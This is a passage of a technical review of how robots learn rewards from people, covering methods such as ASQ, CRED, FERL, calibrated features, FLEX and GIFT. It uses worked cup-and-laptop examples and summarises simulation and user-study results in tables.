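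Suppose someone guides the cup past the laptop five times, at distances of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 m and heights of 0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10 m. The variance of the distance is 0.025 m² and that of the height is 0.00005 m², so the person seems to have attended to the height and not to the laptop.

Raw variances are hard to compare because some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate people attending to each possible subset of the features, and record how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't. ASQ then calculates which subset of neglected features would best explain the variances in the real demonstrations.

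A feature can also vary because it has nothing to do with the task. To avoid asking about irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, ASQ first has a large language model, GPT-5.2, judge which features a typical person would care about. Reducing the number of features also keeps the calculation manageable, since eight features have 256 subsets and twenty have over a million.

The robot then tells the person what it is uncertain about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it assigns the laptop feature high reliability in the new demonstrations and low reliability in the old ones. It does the reverse for the other features, because a person who concentrates on the laptop may neglect the rest.

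#### Simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues simulated a seven-joint arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. A simulated teacher first gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then as many as five more on whatever the robot asked about. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test motions it ranked highest.

When the initial demonstrations neglected one feature, ASQ did better than asking about features at random and almost as well as a robot that knew which feature the teacher had neglected. ASQ kept its advantage with two neglected features, but how large it was depended on the pair. Neglecting the height above the table had little effect on performance, because motions that did well on the other three features often did well on height too. After the researchers added four irrelevant objects, ASQ matched or beat random requests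 in every condition.

The simulated teachers completely ignored any feature they neglected, which makes it easy to detect. Merker and colleagues consider this assumption conservative for the extra demonstrations, since real people would probably still pay some attention to the other features.

#### Twelve people with a real arm

The user study tested whether it helps to tell people what the robot hasn't learned. Twelve people each taught a real arm to carry a mug under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first performed the best motion under its current reward. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it hadn't learned. The researchers told everyone beforehand to keep the mug upright, close to the table and away from electronics and people. Under each condition, each person gave three demonstrations about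 distance to people and three about the laptop, for 216 in all.

| Condition | Change in true reward | Workload (lower is better) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Explanations led to significantly better rewards than either alternative (p < .001). In the other two conditions, the additional demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on average. The differences are small. A change of 0.021 is about 2% of the scale, which covers the full range of true rewards among the test motions. Merker and colleagues found no significant difference in workload or preference. Some people preferred the rollout because it gave them a concrete motion to repair, although after watching it they often misjudged which feature was the problem.

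Most of the benefit seems to depend on the weighting. When the researchers pooled the explanation demonstrations with the earlier ones without weighting them, the reward changed by −0.017, much the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183). In practice, the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was concentrating on.

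The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers chose it. The study therefore tests how people respond to a correct question. The evidence that ASQ finds the right question comes from simulation. Even a correct question can be ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and moved the mug closer than they had before, while others kept it as far away as they could.

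ASQ can also miss a neglected feature that happens not to vary. If the laptop sits in a corner throughout, all the demonstrations will pass it at a similar distance, as they would if the person were paying careful attention to it.

### Asking for comparisons instead

With ASQ, someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature is asked for more demonstrations. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues used the same diagnosis to choose which pairs of motions to show the person.

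A robot that starts from demonstrations alone may be confidently wrong about a feature they neglected. If it chooses questions by information gain, it then avoids asking about that feature. In the cup example, comparing the straight path with the detour gave 0.41 bits to a robot that thought both laptop weights equally likely. If demonstrations that neglected the laptop have left the robot 95% sure that the weight is 0, the same question seems to give only 0.09 bits, so it will probably ask about something else.

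The new method revises the belief before the questions start. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features the person attended to, discards what they implied about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. The information-gain measure then favours questions about the neglected features without any further change.

In simulation, the rewritten belief improved on standard questioning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the rewritten belief and the sentence naming the uncertain feature each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when used with the other. If ASQ wrongly classifies a feature as well taught, the robot will keep its mistaken belief about that feature and ask few questions to correct it.

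### Changing the scene to separate rival rewards

Some pairs of rewards predict the same behaviour in the scene used for teaching. In the earlier example, one reward penalised being near the laptop and the other penalised being near the spot where the laptop always stood. These favour different paths once the laptop moves, so a single comparison in the rearranged scene could show which one better matches what the person wants.

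*CRED* (March 2026) automates the search for such scenes. The method has two nested steps:

1. For a given scene, draw many possible sets of weights from the robot's belief, keep a varied few, and plan the best motion for each. Of all the pairs of these motions, pick the one with the highest information gain.
2. Repeat this for different scenes, using a search method that predicts which scene is worth trying next, and show the person the best pair found.

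The search could move the objects in a simulated tabletop task and change the road surfaces in a delivery task. With 10 simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.979 on the tabletop task and 0.906 on the delivery task, where 1 is perfect. A version that couldn't change the scene did worse or learned more slowly, as did most versions that changed it at random.

In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding motions over electronics, so they could compare the learned rewards with a known answer. The table gives medians.

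| Method | Correlation, tabletop | Correlation, delivery | Workload (lower is better) | "Easy to choose" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random motions in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Motions based on the robot's average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

All of *CRED*'s advantages in correlation were significant except the one over random motions in the tabletop task. Random motions had looked competitive in the delivery simulation, but people found them hard to compare, which tests with simulated users can't show. *CRED*'s main drawback is the computation it needs, since it has to plan several motions for every scene it considers.

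*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* has the person move objects while the robot repeats the same motion, until that motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the change. In one simulated test, a laptop mattered but the cup next to it didn't. None of the models learned from corrections to the arm that the laptop was the reason for them. When the teaching consisted of moving the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right feature. The researchers produced this teaching themselves and have not yet run a user study.

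### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What the person does | What the engineer must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating β | Teaches as usual | A list of features, and for corrections a set of labelled pushes | A missing feature that changes along with a listed one |
| ASQ with demonstrations | Demonstrates again, concentrating on a named feature | A list that includes the neglected feature, and simulated teachers | A neglected feature that happened not to vary |
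| ASQ with comparisons | Chooses between motions, with a named feature in mind | The same, plus a pool of motions to show | The same |
| *CRED* | Chooses between motions in altered scenes | A list of features, a simulator with a changeable scene, and time to compute | Any wish that the listed features can't express |

Only the β estimate can indicate that the list is incomplete. The other methods assume the right feature is already on it, so they can lead the robot to ask the wrong question. In the example of the empty cup, a person avoiding a colleague would pass the laptop at whatever distance was convenient. If the colleague sat somewhere different each time, the distance to the laptop would vary widely. ASQ would then flag the laptop as neglected, and the robot would ask for demonstrations about it, although the person doesn't care about it.

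β alone can't settle the matter either, because neglecting a listed feature lowers it too. The two methods could work in sequence. The robot would ask about the features that vary, and estimate β again from the new demonstrations. If β stayed low even though the person was concentrating on the named feature, an incomplete list would be a more likely explanation than inattention. None of these papers tests this combination.

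## Extending the reward to new objectives, objects and contexts

Four methods try to repair a reward that leaves something out, and they differ mainly in how much teaching they need from the person. With FERL, the person moves the arm through about ten short traces. Calibrated features need about 100 answers to simple questions. FLEX needs a typed sentence and some demonstrations, and GIFT needs no new teaching. FLEX and GIFT save effort by using a language model to predict what the person is likely to want, so they work best for wishes that most people share.

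### FERL: tracing the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced FERL, and Bobu and colleagues published a fuller version in 2022. When a person's push results in a low β (see the previous section), the robot asks them to teach it the missing feature.

The person teaches a new feature with feature traces. A trace is a short movement of the arm that starts where the feature is strongest and ends where it no longer matters. To teach distance from a colleague, the person holds the gripper beside the colleague, moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, and repeats this in several directions and from several heights. The person doesn't have to assign a number to any position. The robot assumes only that the feature's value never rises along a trace, and that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

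A small neural network learns the feature from pairs of states, using the same comparison formula as the reward networks but with feature values in place of scores. For two states from the same trace, training pushes the probability that the earlier one has the higher value towards 1. For two starts or two ends of different traces, it pushes the probability that one has a higher value than the other towards 0.5. A few traces provide many training pairs. The average trace in the experiments had 31 states, and ten traces of that length give 4,650 ordered pairs (465 each), plus 90 pairs made of two starts or two ends.

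The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, which leaves its plan unchanged. It uses the earlier push that it couldn't explain to update only the new feature's weight, and plans again.

FERL relies on the β check to detect a missing feature, so it can miss one when different weights on the existing features would explain the person's correction. In the cup example, suppose the colleague is sitting at (0.5, 0.5) and the person pushes the cup from h = 0.3 to h = 0.1 to give the colleague room. A laptop weight of 0.4 instead of 1.2 would explain that push perfectly, so β stays high and the robot never asks for traces. The person would have to start teaching the feature without being asked.

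#### How well the traces work

Someone familiar with the method taught six features on a real seven-joint arm. Four traces were enough to teach distance to the table and distance to a laptop. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, needed more traces and was learned only approximately.

Twelve novices then taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one, which several found frustrating. Their features were far better than untrained networks (p < .0001) and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = .0964). All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Novices may find it harder to notice an unstated wish and work out how to trace it, particularly for something as vague as comfort.

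Bobu and colleagues also compared FERL with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. With one feature missing, FERL's reward was closer to the true one however much data the two methods had. Unlike most work on repairing rewards, this test also optimised paths under the learned rewards. TrajOpt planned paths between 100 random starts and goals, and those planned with FERL's reward scored better on the true reward (p = .0001). FERL still learned the more accurate reward when it used the novices' traces and the network used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

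That advantage disappeared when the robot started with no features and had to combine several that novices had taught, probably because the errors in each feature added up. Mehta and Losey's network, which also learned from corrections, did beat FERL when features were missing.

Adding a wrong feature can make the reward worse. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking whether the longer feature list now explains the original push, or showing the person the learned feature and letting them reject it, but they tested neither.

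*Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) points out that tracing also has a practical drawback, because the person has to put the arm into undesirable or unsafe positions. To teach the laptop feature, for example, the person starts with the cup above the laptop. Using an empty cup would be a sensible precaution, and using a virtual robot seen through a headset avoids the danger.

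#### Features that depend on the state of an object

FERL's network receives the positions of objects but not their condition, so it can't learn to avoid a laptop only when the cup is open. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* extends FERL with inputs for each object's type and for properties such as open, fragile or hot. It also describes positions relative to the objects. Moving the laptop 10 cm to the left then gives the same relative position as moving the gripper 10 cm to the right, so the person can trace a feature by moving either one.

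To teach the open-cup rule, the researchers traced the laptop feature with an open cup. They then gave the same number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which every state should have the same value. FERL learned the same feature for both cups. Two versions of the new model reduced the error for the closed cup to almost zero, although in other tests they marked too wide an area around the laptop as bad. An engineer still has to enter each object's properties by hand.

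### Calibrated features: learning how context matters

An open cup is either open or not, but many contexts change by degrees. Calibrated features, from Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, handle gradual changes. A small network takes the ordinary feature and the whole state, and returns an adjusted feature:

φ′ᵢ(s) = networkᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted features, so the weights can stay the same when the context changes.

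If the laptop penalty in the cup example shrinks in proportion as the cup empties, the adjusted feature is f · max(0, 0.4 − |h|), where f is how full the cup is, from 0 to 1. With the usual weight of 1.2, the best path is h = 0.3f. A full cup passes at 0.3 m, a half-full one at 0.15 m, and an empty one goes straight over the laptop. For someone who worries twice as much about the laptop, the robot has to relearn only the weight, which becomes 2.4. It then carries a half-full cup at 0.3 m and a full one at 0.4 m.

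To train the network, the robot shows a person two states and asks which one better respects a named feature. If the feature is distance to the laptop, the person might choose an empty cup close to the laptop over a full cup at the same distance. They can also answer that the two are equal, for example when the stove is cold in both. These answers teach the network which parts of the state make no difference.

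#### Simulated teachers

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a block, a cup or a kitchen utensil near a stove, and varied the block's weight, the cup's fullness, the utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat. The comparison methods learned from the same number of preliminary questions, but these were about the overall rewards of up to 50 simulated people. Every method was then tested on ten new rewards, with only a few questions about each. The table gives the share of state pairs that the learned reward ordered correctly when context affected all three features.

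| What the arm carried | Best comparison method, 5 questions | Calibrated features, 5 questions | Best comparison method, 10 questions | Calibrated features, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 74.2% | 80.8% | 77.3% | 84.8% |
| Cup | 71.4% | 80.7% | 72.6% | 82.4% |
| Utensil | 75.4% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 82.3% |

When context affected only one feature, the gain reached about 15 percentage points. That test favoured calibrated features, though, because the affected feature was specified for the method and all the preliminary questions were about that feature.

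Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the questions. This excludes the preliminary questions, 100 for one feature and 300 for three. If calibrated features need 5 questions where another method needs 50, and both need 100 preliminary questions, the totals for a first reward are 105 and 150, a saving of 30%. For ten rewards that share the same preliminary questions, the totals are 150 and 600. The method is therefore worthwhile when one robot serves several people or learns several tasks.

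The test compared single states, not whole motions, so it doesn't show what a planner would do with these rewards. The learned features also sometimes kept varying when the stove was off or the cup was empty, though they should have been constant. This is probably because randomly chosen pairs seldom include a completely empty cup. A planner using such a feature might keep taking the detour with an empty cup, which the method should prevent.

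#### Twelve people teaching their own preferences

In the user study, 12 people taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each, which the researchers expected to take 8 to 10 minutes. Participants then rated how well the learned features matched their wishes, on a scale from 4 to 28, without knowing how many answers each feature was learned from.

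| Answers used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary feature) | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

Fifty answers per feature seem to be about enough. Participants rated a coloured map of the feature's values rather than the robot's behaviour. The study therefore shows that people can teach the feature, but not whether the resulting motions suit them.

Their preferences also varied. Seven of the 12 wanted the hand further from the stove as it got hotter, and the other five wanted variations on this. One of the five made an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula. A robot that followed the most common preference would have been at least slightly wrong for many of them.

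### FLEX: a sentence that edits the feature list

FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), lets the person simply say what is wrong. The person watches a motion and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o, then edits the list of features in three steps:

1. Add. The model decides whether the current features already cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it.
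2. Generalise. The model works out the purpose behind the correction, here protecting devices from liquid, and widens the feature from the laptop to all electronics.
3. Remove. The model considers each feature in turn and drops any that doesn't matter for the task, such as distance to a bowl.

The robot uses the sentence only to determine which features matter. It relearns their weights from demonstrations, so it would ignore the "even further" in a request to stay even further from the laptop.

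*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced ALGAE, a method that adds features with a language model. ALGAE gives the model the person's demonstration and the robot's own plan, and prompts it to name the missing feature that would best explain the difference. It adds that feature, relearns the weights and repeats until the plan matches the demonstration. In simulation, Peng and colleagues judged the match using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. ALGAE also never removes a feature.

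#### Seven ways for the list to be wrong

The FLEX researchers tested seven kinds of faulty feature list in a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding things such as a stove or lava. Each scenario needed a different combination of edits to the list. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. Besides ALGAE, they compared FLEX with MFE, which starts with a long list and only removes features, and USF, which asks the language model to rewrite the whole list at once.

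| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so it isn't surprising that methods with only one of them did worse. The comparison with USF is more informative. USF could have made any edit and was still erratic, which suggests that splitting the job into steps helps.

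When the researchers ran each step separately 105 times, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and removing 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one mistake. The high rewards in the table suggest that many of these mistakes don't change the robot's path, at least in a small grid.

The generated code needs checking as well. The researchers' example code for the robot arm averages the penalty over all matching objects. Suppose a cup robot with the correct electronics weight of 1.2 detects the laptop in its usual place and a phone at the far end of the table. The phone is harmless at that distance, but averaging over both objects halves the laptop's penalty. The best path then moves closer to the laptop, from h = 0.3 to h = 0.15, a regret of 0.045. Adding the penalties would avoid this.

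#### Five corrections in a row

The next test followed a simulated seven-joint arm through five corrections, with the scene changing each time. The coffee version went as follows:

| Stage | What is on the table | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl." (a mistake by the user) |
| 2 | The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." |
| 3 | The bowl, overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" |
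| 4 | A phone, overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." |
| 5 | The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" |

In stage 4, a robot whose reward accounts only for laptops still behaves correctly because the phone is in the same place as the laptop. The fault shows only when the laptop is gone.

FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well in all five scenes, including those it had already seen and those it had not yet reached. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as corrections accumulated, because they added irrelevant features and overfitted to the latest scene. These results are averages that include versions with a lit candle and with a bowling ball.

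#### The user study

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections, five each for FLEX, ALGAE and MFE. They watched the arm in simulation for safety, since some of the competing methods made it move erratically. Participants rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for doing the task well (p = .035), understanding what they meant (p = .006) and not changing things they hadn't asked it to change (p = .047). They rated it significantly above MFE only for understanding what they meant (p = .031). Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

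The researchers showed every participant the target motion, so participants described a preference they had been given. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the right reward by the end of each sequence. No one has yet used FLEX to correct a physical arm and observed how it responds.

### GIFT: reusing the old reward for new objects

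When a new object appears, GIFT (Amin and colleagues) keeps the learned reward unchanged and changes the scene description that the robot feeds into it. The person doesn't have to say anything.

Before the robot starts work, a language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary motions, such as the shortest path, and summarises the difference as an intent, for example keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. When a new object appears, the model decides whether it is relevant to that intent. The robot treats a relevant object as the one it was taught about and an irrelevant object as a distraction. In both cases, the object's position stays the same.

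If a tablet replaces the laptop in the cup example, a robot with only a laptop feature carries the cup straight over the tablet, with a regret of 0.18. GIFT treats the tablet as a laptop, so the cup passes at h = 0.3 and the regret is zero. Conversely, if the model wrongly classifies a wooden bowl as something that water would damage, the robot makes an unnecessary detour, which also has a regret of 0.18 in this example.

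The judgement is all or nothing, so the reward gives the tablet the same weight as the laptop. Someone who cares less about an old tablet can express that only by teaching the robot further.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. The robot had to predict which of two motions a person would prefer when the scene contained new objects. They compared GIFT with methods that matched new objects to old ones by appearance, by verbal description, or with a language model that didn't know the intent. GIFT did about 20% better than the next best method on the backpack and drawer tasks, and about 7% better on the other two. The paper gives the number of unseen objects as more than 50 in one place, but elsewhere gives that number as the total, including training objects.

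The backpack and drawer tasks are harder because the same object can be relevant or not depending on the purpose. A robot that goes by names or appearance and has seen someone pack a paintbrush may pack a toothbrush and leave out the modelling clay. Without the intent, the language model often missed relevant objects.

On a real arm, GIFT gave the highest scores to packing the modelling clay and to storing a phone among other valuables. The arm chose from only four candidate motions each time, one for each object, so this tests whether it picks the right object, not whether it takes a good path there. Amin and colleagues also prove a limit on the error the substitution can introduce. The proof assumes that objects the model rates as similar have similar rewards, which would not hold if the rating were wrong.

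### Relearning the reward as a network

With a network like Mehta and Losey's, the person can keep demonstrating, correcting and ranking without knowing whether the problem is a missing feature, a new object or a different context.

The network still needs more teaching to work out which parts of the state matter, and language can help here too. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, train a network on demonstrations that each come with an instruction. Given "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. During training, the software adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the network if its score changes:

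total loss = demonstration loss + λ · (average change in score when irrelevant numbers change)

Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be riskier, because a single mistake by the language model could hide something important. With the penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh such a mistake.

If an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that combine language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. One network handles many preferences, so a new instruction doesn't require retraining. But the network's state includes only the gripper, the table, a laptop and a person, so it can't take a tablet into account.

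### Which repair fits which problem

| Method | What the person does | What it repairs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning a network | Demonstrates, corrects and ranks | Anything the state can express | Too little or too uniform teaching |
| FERL | Traces the feature about ten times | A missing feature | A feature that is hard to trace |
| Calibrated features | Answers 50 to 100 questions per feature, then a few about the reward | A changed context | A context that the state doesn't record |
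| FLEX | Types a sentence, with demonstrations to set the weights | A missing feature or new objects | An unusual wish |
| GIFT | Nothing new | New objects | An unusual wish or a wrong object description |

ASQ addresses the problem of a feature that is on the list but that the person barely taught, which none of the four repairs deals with specifically. The methods could work together. For example, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues point out that a language model could write the ordinary features that their method then adjusts. Nobody has tested a robot that chooses among several repairs, and such a robot would first have to identify which kind of problem it had.

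Personal and counterintuitive wishes are hard for FLEX and GIFT. For example, one participant in the calibrated-features study wanted the arm kept clear of the stove even when the stove was cold, which a language model would probably not predict. GIFT also can't yet detect when its output is uncertain, so it never prompts the person for clarification. FERL and calibrated features can in principle learn such wishes because the person teaches them directly, so the extra effort is most worthwhile for people with unusual preferences.

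Wrong information about an object makes all of these methods less reliable to some degree. GIFT and FLEX rely on written properties, which were accurate in the experiments. If the camera system labels the tablet a chopping board, GIFT will treat it as harmless and the cup will pass over it. FERL and calibrated features don't use labels in the same way, but their experiments also assumed accurate object positions. A hard constraint on distance from every object would still protect the tablet, but it would also cause needless detours around real chopping boards.

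Dynamic tasks are largely untested. FERL's features and calibrated features each describe a single state, which in the experiments included positions but not speeds, so they couldn't represent a preference for slowing down near people or not sloshing the coffee. Adding speed to the state would make such features possible, though Bobu and colleagues expect people to find slowing down harder to trace than distance. FLEX's code takes whole trajectories as input and so could calculate speed, but its researchers tested only slow movements of rigid objects, and they suggest that language alone may not be enough to describe dynamic tasks and soft materials.
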